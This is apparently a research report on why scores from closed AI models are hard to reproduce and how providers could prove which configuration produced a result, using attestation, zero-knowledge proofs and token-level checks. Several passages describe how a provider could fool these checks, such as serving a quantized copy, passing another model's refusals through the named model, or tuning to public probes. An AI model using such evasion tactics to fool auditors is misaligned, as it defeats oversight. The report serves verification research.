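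With everything held fixed, the best and worst of ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Temperature zero didn't remove the variation. Qwen3-32B with one scaffold scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. On one bug, two runs of that model at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "search" and the other with "check". The "search" run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the "check" run searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

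The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. Two single runs of the same agent would therefore have to differ by more than about 4 points before the gap was significant at the 5% level. The number of runs each side needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ is roughly

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. For $\sigma=1.5$ points, this gives 9 runs for a 2-point difference and 36 for a 1-point difference. A replicator who runs an agent once and scores 3 points below the published result has not shown that anything is wrong.

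The same experiments also show how much method can affect scores. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the bugs at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same scaffold. If the temperature was unreported, a replicator who guessed wrong could see an 11-point drop and blame the provider. Changing the scaffold had a larger effect, with Devstral-2 scoring 63.5% on one and 34.9% on the other.

### How many models have gone

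An outside group may be able to recover a missing setting from someone's notes, but not a closed model that its provider has shut down. Dong and colleagues estimated how many studies this affects by searching 74,029 language processing papers for the names of models. They found 20,575 papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. As of June 2026, 71.6% of these had used at least one version whose provider had announced its retirement, and 34.3% had used at least one that was already shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot.

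The 34.3% includes papers in which the model that was shut down was one of several. In 1,348 papers, or about 6.6%, every closed model from the three companies had been shut down. That is a better estimate of how many papers contain closed-model work that can no longer be repeated at all, though it is probably low, because many papers named their models too vaguely to match with a shutdown date.

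Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, found 8,931 mentions of widely used models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model had been retired before publication or had a retirement date within two years of it. A third of the papers that cited Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it. The 41.6% figure is now too low, because the researchers counted GPT-4o, which had 1,318 mentions, as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since announced one. The snapshots OpenAI plans to retire include gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which the researchers used to extract the model names for their study.

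### Should repeatable research use open weights?

Some researchers conclude that work others must be able to repeat should use open-weight models. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* A downloaded model stays the same, and a researcher can run it without the hidden prompts and filters of a commercial product. They argue that a finding from a closed service reliably applies only to the runs that produced it. They advise researchers to use open weights wherever possible, and want reviewers to be able to reject papers that use closed models without justification and safeguards. Wolfrath and colleagues also recommend archiving the weights alongside the paper.

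Open weights remove the uncertainty about which model was tested if the researcher keeps the file and runs it. Companies that host open models may return answers that differ from those of the published weights, as Gao and colleagues found, so Michaelov and colleagues go too far when they say that these companies also solve the versioning problem. Even with open weights, results may not be exactly repeatable, as Bjarnason found with three open models. But open weights let a replicator look for the cause of a different result in method, software or chance.

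The main objection is that results on an open model don't describe the closed systems that most people use. A refusal rate measured on Qwen is not evidence of how often ChatGPT refuses. Dong and colleagues make this point about studies of newly released systems, where the newest model is the subject of the research rather than a tool chosen for it. Michaelov and colleagues largely agree, and accept closed models for research on how deployed AI affects and harms people, and for showing that a system can do something at all. If a hosted model once gave working instructions for a weapon, a saved transcript is still evidence of that even if nobody can get the same answer again.

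The choice therefore depends on what the claim is about. A researcher who wants to know whether a new way of writing prompts improves accuracy can usually test it on an open model, and should, because the claim isn't about a particular product. A safety evaluator making a claim about M has to test M, and can add an open model as a control. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) studies whether AI can judge emotion in video. It tests Google's closed Gemini Flash models to see what the best systems can do. It also tests open models and records their exact revisions so that others can download the same files.

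## What should be recorded and kept when an evaluation is run?

M refused 90 times in March and 78 times in May, and the difference is hard to explain mainly because so much of the evidence has to come from March. If the provider has since changed or retired M, nobody can go back and collect it. On the day of the test, the March group could easily have recorded everything it knew about the system and saved samples of M's behaviour. With the provider's help, it could also have arranged to test the same version of M again later.

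### One record, field by field

The entries below are invented. The last column gives the source of each entry, because an evaluator can observe what its own software sent and received but must rely on the provider's account of what happened in between.

| Field | Entry for the March test | Explanation it can help to exclude | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested model name | m-2026-02 | Method: the groups asked for different models | Evaluator |
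| Returned model name | m-2026-02 on all 100 responses | System: an openly reported switch of model | Provider |
| Time | 12 March, with a UTC time for each request | System: any announced change that falls outside the period between the tests | Evaluator |
| Endpoint | Developer's own API, with its address and interface version | System: a different host | Evaluator for the address, provider for what runs behind it |
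| Region and account | Requests from London, standard paid tier | System: differences between users | Evaluator for the account, provider for its effect |
| Requests | System prompt and all 100 requests, word for word and in order | Method: different wording | Evaluator |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Temperature 1, limit of 2,000 tokens, reasoning effort not set | Method: different settings | Evaluator for the values sent, provider for the values applied |
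| Tools and agent software | None | Method: a different scaffold | Evaluator, unless the provider supplies them |
| Safeguards | Standard public filters, version unknown | System: a changed filter | Provider |
| Fallbacks | Off | System: another model's answers | Provider |
| Raw responses | All 100, with error messages, stop reasons and request numbers | Error: a miscount | Evaluator |
| Grader | Judge model, its version and instructions, and the commit hash of the scoring code | Method: a different rule for refusals | Evaluator for a local judge, provider for a hosted one |
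| Runs | One | Chance, if there are several | Evaluator |

When a request leaves out a setting, recording "not set" is more useful than leaving the entry blank. The provider's default applies in that case, and the provider can change that default, as Anthropic did with reasoning effort in Claude Code. A setting that the evaluator sent may also fail to reach the model, as in the case Epoch AI found. An accurate record of the request then misstates the setting used in the run.

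Evaluators should record the full requests because framing alone can change a model's behaviour. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, cite a UK AISI finding that scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a model showed internal signs of recognising a test on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. If the May group tidies up the March prompts, they may look more or less like a test.

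A hosted judge model has the same problem, because its provider may change it between runs. The evaluator can avoid this by using an open-weight judge and keeping a copy of the weights. Otherwise, the evaluator should save the judge's answers so that others can see how it decided each case.

Many APIs give each request an ID. An outsider can't look anything up with it, but the provider's staff can use it to find the request in their server logs, if they still have them. An auditor who later gets access to those logs can use the saved IDs to connect the published result to the routing and filters that handled each request.

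The entry for safeguards is the weakest. An evaluator can ask the provider in writing for the filter's version or the date of its last change, and attach the reply. The reply is still only the provider's claim, but a dated statement is easier to compare with later disclosures than "version unknown".

With this record, the May group could find most errors and differences in method without contacting anyone. The group couldn't rule out an unannounced change to M, because every entry about the system's internals comes from the provider.

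### What the proposed standards ask for

Several groups have proposed standard forms for reporting evaluations. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides a template for audits of any kind. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) provides a summary sheet for one model's results, and Pattnayak and Bhatia proposed a ten-field form for systems that chain several steps together. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public database that combines results from many sources and flags missing information. *Best Practice* (2026) is government guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

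| Standard | Identity of the model | Settings and serving | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards, April 2025 (Staufer and colleagues) | Scope, such as model or scaffold | Auditors' access and resources; conditions that make the result obsolete | Whether auditors tested with or without them |
| EvalCards, November 2025 (Dhar and colleagues) | Model name; outside assessments must match the tested version | Prompting method; no date or endpoint in the sample cards | No field in the sample cards |
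| ReproEvalCard, July 2026 (Pattnayak and Bhatia) | Name and version of the model and of any judge | Sampling settings, tools, seeds and number of runs | No field |
| Evaluation Cards, June 2026 (Reuel and colleagues) | A common identifier for variant names | Temperature and output limit; for agents, also the test software, plan and limits | Not among the minimal fields |
| Best Practice, July 2026 (International Network) | Model version and provider | All relevant settings, code version and any known serving details | On or off, with reasons |

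Audit Cards includes an unusual and useful item, the condition that would make an evaluation obsolete. For M, the entry might be "any change to the weights or the misuse filter". The evaluator can record this in March, but outsiders won't know when the condition has been met unless the provider tells them.

EvalCards suits models that people can download. Dhar and colleagues object to an older format, FactSheets, partly because it documents a whole service, which may combine several models and depend on how a company deploys them. That objection is fair for OLMo 2 and Qwen3, the open models in the sample EvalCards, because a reader can use the name to find the model's file. With M, the evaluator tested the service, so a replicator will need the details about it that the card leaves out.

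Reuel and colleagues treat gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 and "OpenAI GPT-4" as variants of one name and map them to a stable identifier. This helps readers find all the results for a model. But gpt-4 was an alias and gpt-4-0613 was a snapshot, so merging them can discard what little readers knew about which version each group tested. The database keeps a list of these variants, but each result also needs to be stored with the name its source used.

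The International Network's guidance comes closest to the full record above. It recommends keeping complete logs of both the tested model and the judge, and labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run. It also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, since a large gap may be the first sign that a host is serving the model badly. This check needs some care, because a gap can also reflect a real difference between models. The o3 that OpenAI released scored far below the preview, and anyone who had kept adjusting the test until it matched the preview's December figures would have hidden that difference.

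This guidance covers automated tests of capability and excludes refusal tests and most issues specific to agents, so it does not apply to M's refusal rate. It also does not specify what a group with little money should record first. Such a group could sensibly start with the exact requests, the raw responses and a few baseline probes, because nobody can recover these later, while the statistics can always be redone.

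The network built on AI 800-2, a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the document describes preliminary, voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released it as a first public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The network was still citing the draft in July, and NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version since. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft for comment, on how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task.

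In guidelines proposed in 2025 for software engineering, Sebastian Baltes and colleagues ask researchers to report the model's version and configuration, the tools around it, the prompts and the interaction logs. They also recommend using an open model as a baseline, which could serve as an open-weight control.

Evaluators rarely report this much. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 2 for full information on a topic, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources, where 13 scored 0 and none scored 2.

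Reuel and colleagues checked about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one of the minimal settings in the table above. Both the developer and an outside group had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' entries for these pairs contained none of the basic settings, and the outside groups' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some settings may be missing because of how the database collects results, since a score copied from a leaderboard can lose settings given in the original report. But the check is also lenient, because a result with a temperature and an output limit passes even if nobody knows which version of the model produced the score.

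### What a log can capture

Evaluation software can fill in much of the record automatically. *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for UK AISI's evaluation software Inspect, shows how this works with models such as Fable 5 that may pass a declined request to another model.

For each response that a fallback model produced, Inspect records the model the evaluator requested, the model that answered, and the number of requests involved. It then totals the fallbacks for each test item, including turns that Anthropic's sticky routing sent straight to the fallback model. Inspect users can find the affected items by filtering the list of results, whereas the Agents' Last Exam evaluators had to search the logs.

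By default, Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary answer, so on a capability test it typically scores zero, the same as a failed attempt. An evaluator can instead have each refusal raise an error that names the model, its role in the test and usually the policy area. The evaluator must also set Inspect to continue after errors, or the first refusal will stop the whole evaluation. The record should also include the number of retries, because agent software can affect the count of refusals. One of Inspect's built-in agents retries a refused step three times by default, while another doesn't retry at all.

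The same evaluation script can test different configurations. Inspect's fallback option works only through Anthropic's own API. If the evaluator reaches the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or runs a batch job, Inspect ignores the option and prints a warning. The fallback model can also differ from the one used in Anthropic's apps. Inspect's documentation lists Opus 4.8 as the only fallback Anthropic permits for Fable 5 in the API, but by August the apps were falling back to Opus 5. A score that includes fallback answers from the API may therefore not describe what app users get.

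According to UK AISI's Inspect page, the API doesn't report why the first model declined if a fallback model then answered, but Anthropic's page lists the refusal category as part of the fallback block. One of the pages may be out of date. An evaluator who has saved the raw responses can check whether they include the category.

Inspect gets the name of the answering model from the provider's response. A log makes that information harder to lose but no more reliable.

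### Baseline probes

Saved answers to a fixed set of queries give later testers something to compare M with that doesn't depend on the provider's description. The March group could proceed as follows:

1. Choose probes that exercise the layers on which the claim depends, which for a refusal rate means the filter as well as the weights.
2. Send each probe several times, on at least three days around the evaluation, with the same account and settings. Mix the probes with the evaluation's own requests.
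3. Save every answer in full, with log probabilities if the API returns them.
4. Publish about half of the probes with their answers, and keep the other half private.
5. Before relying on the result later, send both halves again and compare the answers with a two-sample test.

Anyone can use the public half of the probes to check M without the March group's help, but the provider can read that half too. If both halves contain similar kinds of probe, and in May the public ones still match but the private ones don't, there is reason to suspect that the provider tuned the new configuration to the public probes.

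The private probes are unpublished, but the provider received them all in March and may have stored them, so the group mixes them with other traffic. Each later check exposes the private probes again, so a group that expects several audits should divide them into batches and use one batch each time. It can publish a hash of the private half in March to prove later that it had already chosen those probes.

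The evaluator pays for all this, and the bill is small. Suppose the group sends 200 short probes ten times on each of three days, with 100 tokens in each request and 50 in each answer. At prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the total is

$$6{,}000\times\left(100\times\frac{\$2}{10^6}+50\times\frac{\$10}{10^6}\right)=\$4.20.$$

Long documents would cost more, and so would the staff time needed to choose good probes. A published list of requests that barely pass a misuse filter would help people who want to get past it, so those probes belong in the private half. The provider may also suspend an account that sends many harmful requests, unless the evaluator has arranged permission.

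Public monitors, such as the one from Leshin and colleagues, run on schedules that evaluators don't control, so an evaluator who wants a baseline from the day of the evaluation usually has to collect it.

### A version that auditors can test again

Probes can show that M has changed, but an auditor needs M itself to answer a question that nobody thought to ask in March.

The provider would copy the whole configuration on the day of the evaluation, including the weights, system prompt, filters, default settings and serving software. It would give the copy a permanent label, which the evaluator would record. When an auditor later asked for the copy, the provider would load it onto suitable machines and open a private endpoint. The auditor would first repeat the March probes. If the answers differed from the baseline by more than the usual noise, either the provider had restored the wrong system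 or something had gone wrong in restoring it.

Keeping the copy costs far less than running it. To illustrate with round figures, a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storage costs $480 a year. To answer requests, the model might need sixteen chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. At $3 per chip per hour, that comes to about $8,000 for a week or $420,000 for a year. It would therefore make sense for the provider to store old versions and load them only when an auditor needs one. The provider could pay for storage, but somebody would have to fund the week of testing, and $8,000 is a lot for a small academic group.

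Old serving software may not run on new chips, and changing the chip alone can alter the answers. Some parts of a configuration also lie outside the model. For Fable 5, the provider would have to preserve the fallback model too. If an agent searches the live web, no company can preserve everything it searches.

Keeping an old version available can be a security risk because it still has its original weaknesses. The June version of Fable 5, for example, didn't have the classifier that Anthropic built to block the Amazon researchers' technique. Anthropic would have good reason to let only vetted auditors use that version, in a controlled setting.

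Some companies already do part of this. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the most expensive part of a configuration to recreate, but the promise doesn't cover the filters and prompts, which change most often, or commit Anthropic to serving old models to auditors. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a retired model, which helps customers who can afford it.

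### Deposit with a third party

If the provider keeps the version, it stays under the control of the company being audited. The provider could instead encrypt the weights, settings and running instructions and deposit them with an independent custodian. The custodian would record a hash of each file. It would also run the March probes on a restored copy, because an untested deposit may lack an essential part. A contract would set out who could open the deposit and when, for example on a regulator's order or if the provider went bankrupt.

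Business software has long had a similar arrangement called escrow, in which a neutral agent holds a program's source code and releases it to customers if the supplier can no longer maintain it. Closed AI models have no comparable routine arrangement. For open-weight models, public downloads serve much the same purpose.

Theft is a much more serious objection here than for ordinary software. A second copy of Mythos 5's weights would give thieves a second target. Dividing the decryption key between the provider and the custodian could lower the risk, but the provider could then block an audit by withholding its part. If a regulator held a third part, and any two parts were enough to open the deposit, no single party could open it or stop the other two from opening it. The custodian would still need very good security, and expensive chips for every test restoration. If the provider paid for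 all of this, the custodian would depend financially on the company it was supposed to check.

A cheaper alternative is to deposit everything except the weights, and a hash of the weights. The custodian could not run M but could tell an auditor whether the system prompt, the filter or the weights file had changed between March and May, if the provider had deposited what it actually ran. That would be enough for many disputes. The deposit would still need protection, because details of the filters could help an attacker.

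### A published change log

A provider can also publish a log of changes as it makes them. Each entry should give the time, the part of the configuration that changed, the model names and routes affected, and the likely effect on behaviour. An entry for Fable 5 might read "1 July, all routes: new cyber classifier, more refusals during routine coding, weights unchanged." The provider should add corrections as new entries without altering old ones. It should keep planned changes, such as DeepSeek's abandoned redirection of V4 Pro, separate from completed ones.

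Keeping the log would mostly take up the provider's staff time. The example entry contains no thresholds or detection methods, and attackers can discover for themselves that a filter has become stricter, though the provider may still object that a detailed log would help them. A more practical difficulty is that, if OpenAI's many fingerprint strings reflect small differences between machines or software builds, a complete log could make the few changes that matter hard to find. The provider could log every change to weights, prompts, filters and default settings, and include a change to hardware or serving software only if it altered the results of a fixed set of tests.

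DeepSeek's log is a working example for model versions, though it includes much less about routing or hardware. A good log would also have to add past faults when they are discovered, as Anthropic has done in its published accounts, so anyone relying on an old result should recheck the log periodically.

If M's provider had logged a looser filter in April, the May group would need only minutes to find a likely explanation for its 78 refusals. If the log had no entry for April, the group would learn much less, because the provider might have missed a change or thought it too small to report.

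## Can a provider prove which configuration produced a result?

A change log is only as reliable as the provider that keeps it. Several techniques replace part of the need to trust the provider with evidence that others can check. They all require either the provider's cooperation or a trusted copy of the model, and most cover less of the configuration than their names suggest.

### What a published hash proves

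The simplest technique is a hash commitment. In March, M's provider publishes a hash of the weights and settings, from which nobody can recover the weights. If an auditor gets access to the files in May, they can recompute the hash. A match shows that these are the files the provider committed to in March.

An outsider could discover a short system prompt from its hash by hashing likely prompts until one matched. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing it and giving the string only to the auditor.

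The provider can also hash each part of the configuration separately and then publish a single hash of the list of hashes. This is a simple version of a Merkle tree. The provider can later prove which filter it committed to by showing the auditor the filter file and the hashes of the other parts. The auditor can then recompute the published hash without seeing the weights.

None of this shows that the provider used the committed files to answer a request. The provider could commit to M's full weights and keep them on a disk, where they would still match the hash, while serving customers a quantized copy.

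### Attestation, step by step

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer. The hardware encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what runs inside. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the researchers use enclaves to connect an evaluation to the model that customers later reach:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a pair of encryption keys.
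2. The chip measures the enclave by hashing its firmware and software image. It signs these hashes and the enclave's public key with a secret key that can't leave the chip.
3. The provider and the auditor check the signature with the hardware maker's public key and compare the hashes with those of the published image. If everything matches, the provider encrypts the weights for this enclave and uploads them, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
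4. The enclave hashes the model and the test, runs the test, and publishes a signed statement that links these hashes to the score.
5. When the model goes into service, another enclave loads the weights and stops if their hash differs from the audited one. With each answer it returns a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

The last step links the answer to the file, which a hash commitment does not do. The provider also never sees the auditor's questions. That would have helped the ARC Prize Foundation, which declined to run its private test on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the prompts.

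Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves and gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 2.2 times the cost of using the same number of unprotected processor cores. An unprotected graphics chip produced 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, so by the paper's prices the enclave cost about 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives this ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares an unprotected processor with the graphics chip.

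Most of that overhead comes from running a language model without a graphics chip. Some newer graphics chips support enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues expect these to bring the overhead down to as little as 5 times, though they haven't measured it. They noted in 2025 that such an enclave couldn't yet span several graphics chips, which would exclude the largest models.

Limited memory forced them to round the prototype's weights to 4 bits. Their protocol can attest that a quantized copy came from a particular original, and they suggest that a provider could then audit the copy and deploy the original. This goes too far, because the attestation proves where the copy came from and not that it behaves like the original. In the prototype, the copy scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the 16-bit model scored 58.9%. (The two runs also differed in how much text the model could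 take in.)

Some companies already offer parts of this to customers. Apple publishes the software images of its Private Cloud Compute service for outsiders to inspect. *Verifiable AI Inference*, a survey by dcolley (2026), lists Tinfoil's Modelwrap, which links the enclave's measurement with a commitment to the model's weights. Ristea and Mavroudis write that attestation at commercial scale would also need a key-management system that doesn't yet exist for AI services.

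### Who still has to be trusted

Anyone who relies on an attestation must trust that the hardware maker designed the enclave well and protects its signing keys. Researchers have broken enclaves, for example through side channels, which are clues, such as timing, that a running chip leaks. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which maker to trust. But this puts the weights in more places, and a single broken enclave could leak them.

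Guarding against the machine's operator is harder. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the attestation on NVIDIA's H100 chips doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. A customer may accept that gap when renting the chip from a cloud company with no particular interest in the customer's data. In an audit, though, the provider may both own the machine and have a reason to cheat. Ristea and Mavroudis likewise exclude the case of a provider that controls the entire attestation infrastructure. Running M in someone else's data centre would reduce this risk.

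### Proofs that don't depend on the chip

A zero-knowledge proof of inference relies on mathematics instead of trust in the hardware. The provider commits to the weights, then computes a proof that the committed weights produce a given reply from a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights, and "zero-knowledge" means that the proof reveals nothing about them.

It may seem odd that someone can check a huge computation without redoing it. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, gives the basic idea. Suppose the provider claims that $AB=C$ for three large matrices. The checker picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether

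$$A(Br)=Cr.$$

This takes only three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, far less work than computing $AB$. If $C$ is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. When the arithmetic is modulo a prime of about two billion, and the checker draws each entry of $r$ at random from all the possible values, a wrong $C$ has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. Real proof systems extend this kind of random check to every step of the model and also hide the weights.

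The proofs require exact integers, but models normally run on rounded decimals whose last digits depend on the hardware and server load. The provider therefore has to build an integer-only version of the model, with a fixed rule for every rounding, and serve that version to customers.

zkLLM, published in 2024, showed that this was possible for a model with 13 billion parameters. It needed 986 seconds to commit to the model and 803 seconds for a proof covering 2,048 tokens. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, repeat a much worse estimate for a 2,000-token reply, of 18 days for the proofs and 23 days for the commitments. That estimate counts a new proof and a new commitment for every token, but the provider has to commit to the model only once. Even so, the method was far too slow for ordinary use. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still called it infeasible for large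 models in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*.

By November 2026, two systems could produce proofs for much larger models. Anthropic and academic collaborators built one of them, FlashProve, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says the aim is for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response. Pogorelec (2026) gives the main figures in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 20 seconds to check. Per graphics chip, proving takes 72 to 94 times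 as much work as ordinary serving.

FlashProve's reported speed of 110 tokens per second is easy to misread, because it counts the tokens in the prompt. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that by default each proof checks only one new token, the model's top choice after a 1,024-token text. A batch of 24 such proofs takes 223 seconds, and

$$\frac{24\times1{,}024}{223}\approx110.$$

The same batch checks only 24 new tokens, or about one every nine seconds. An optional mode checks every token of a finished reply, but by a looser rule than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cuts short still passes as complete.

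Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the sampling and where the model stopped. The random seed comes partly from a number the customer supplies, so the provider can't try many seeds and keep the answer it likes best. On one graphics chip, Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. That is about 50 times as long as Sable's integer version of the model takes to process the same text, and about 90 times as long as a standard 8-bit version takes in ordinary serving software. A proof costs 6.4 cents and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

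Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so for now Sable suits open-weight models.

Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. It scores 81.8% on MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original. The MMLU scores are close, but the proof applies only to the integer version. A provider that adopted Sable would have a new configuration, which evaluators would have to test.

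Other published speeds call for some caution. Noze reports that a start-up called Attestable announced 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but as of 12 August 2026 outsiders could not rerun the test. *NanoZK* (2026) projects its times for GPT-2 on graphics chips from smaller tests on ordinary processors.

The guarantee a valid proof gives also has practical limits. FlashProve's designers proved their protocol's security in the proof-checking language Lean, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. A person still has to compare them.

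An overhead of 50 to 90 times would be too expensive for every customer's request but is affordable for an evaluation. At Sable's prices, proving all 100 of the March group's requests would cost at most $6.40. After release, an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample of responses. The provider would sign each response as it sent it and store what it needed for a proof, and the auditor would choose which responses to check only afterward. Proving one response in a thousand at 50 times the normal cost adds about 5% to the provider's computing bill. Checking 50 random responses would almost certainly expose a provider that sent a tenth of its requests to another system.

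*Maverick* (2026) instead gives part of the work to the customer. The server does the large multiplications, and the customer's computer checks them as the reply comes in. The server does no work beyond ordinary inference. For Llama 4, the customer's computer needed up to 7 gigabytes of memory.

### Recomputing the answer on a trusted copy

Someone with a trusted copy of the model can check a reply by running the model on the prompt and the finished reply together. This is faster than generating the reply because the model processes all the tokens in parallel. However, the results differ slightly between runs even when the provider used the model it claimed.

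With TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer and sends them in compressed form with the reply. The checker runs the reply through the trusted copy and compares the activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models missed small changes such as quantization. When they fitted a threshold to each model, they could detect 4-bit quantization from TOPLOC's data within a few tokens. Their own method, Activation-DiFR, also detected it within a few tokens and sends 25% to 75% less data.

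Activation records show that the reply went through the named model but not that the model wrote it. A provider could take text from anywhere, run it through the model, and send the resulting activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this saves the provider no money, since it still has to run the full model, but a provider could have other motives for cheating. If it wanted M to pass a refusal test, for example, it could have a stricter model write the refusals and then run them through M to get valid records.

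Token-DiFR, from the same researchers, closes this gap by checking how the model chose each token. Common serving software picks a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same random seed, they add the same noise. With $\ell_i$ for the logit of token $i$, $g_i$ for its noise and $T$ for the temperature, the total is

$$z_i=\ell_i+T\,g_i.$$

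The checker finds the token with the highest total, $\hat t$, and compares it with the token the provider returned, $t^*$:

$$\delta=z_{\hat t}-z_{t^*}.$$

Suppose the checker's totals are 2.35 for "have" and 2.30 for "know", and the provider returned "know". Then $\delta$ is 0.05, which rounding could easily produce. If the provider had returned a token with a total of 0.35, $\delta$ would be 2, which rounding would hardly ever produce. The checker averages $\delta$ over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs.

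In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the provider and the checker agreed on more than 98% of tokens when both were honest. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect lower precision in the model's cache, the memory of the text so far. For one of the three models, the average score couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the promised 1.0 when honest runs could come from different types of chip.

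One honest set-up, which used different serving software, differed from the reference about as much as the lower-precision cache did. The researchers left it out of their main results. They say it is up to the user whether to accept such a difference. Ristea and Mavroudis's definition also leaves open whether such a difference is material.

Deterministic serving would remove most of this uncertainty. If honest runs always match exactly, a single mismatched token proves that something differs. If a quantized copy would choose a different token 3% of the time, the chance that 200 tokens would all match is $0.97^{200}\approx0.2\%$, treating the tokens as independent. The checker would need the same serving software and type of chip as the provider, and a harmless change of chip could also cause a mismatch.

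Anyone can already use Token-DiFR on an open-weight model at temperature zero, where there is no random seed to share. For a closed model, the provider has to give the weights to the checker, who might be an auditor or the custodian of a deposited version. The checker also needs the exact text the model received, including any hidden system prompt.

| Method | What a successful check shows | Who must cooperate | Cost | Largest model tested |
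|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The files are the ones committed to earlier | Provider | Reading the files once | Any size |
| Attestation (Schnabl and colleagues) | The measured software and weights gave this answer, if the hardware is sound | Provider and hardware maker | 2.2 times ordinary processors | 8 billion parameters, at 4 bits |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | The committed integer model gives this next token | Provider | 72–94 times ordinary serving | 400 billion, about 17 billion active |
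| Sable (Solberg) | The committed integer model gave this whole reply | Provider | 41–50 times its own serving | 32 billion |
| Activation records (TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR) | The reply went through a model that closely matches the copy | Provider and holder of a copy | A few bytes per token and one rerun | 30 billion |
| Token-DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | The tokens fit the copy, its settings and the seed, within normal noise | Holder of a copy; provider for the seed | One rerun | 30 billion |

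Behavioural tests such as API-TAIL need no help from the provider, but their evidence is weaker than any of these checks.

### The parts outside the boundary

The main objection to these methods is that a proof about weights does not cover the rest of the service. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) says such proofs give assurance about "a precisely specified computation", so they cover the system prompt, filters and router only if the specification includes them.

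In a blog post, Kind divides the guarantee a customer wants into four parts: the service passes on the customer's input unchanged, passes on the settings unchanged, runs the requested model, and returns that model's output unchanged. A proof about weights covers the third part. A hidden system prompt can break the first, and a filter that replaces the answer can break the fourth.

Suppose M consists of a router in front of two models, A and B. Each model runs in its own enclave and signs its answers, but the router runs on an ordinary server. On the March group's requests, A refuses 95% and B refuses 70%. In March the router sends 80% of requests to A, and M's refusal rate is

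$$0.80\times95\%+0.20\times70\%=90\%.$$

By May the provider has changed the router to save money, and only 32% of requests go to A:

$$0.32\times95\%+0.68\times70\%=78\%.$$

Neither model has changed, and every answer in both months has a valid signature from a model the auditor tested. But M's refusal rate has dropped by 12 points.

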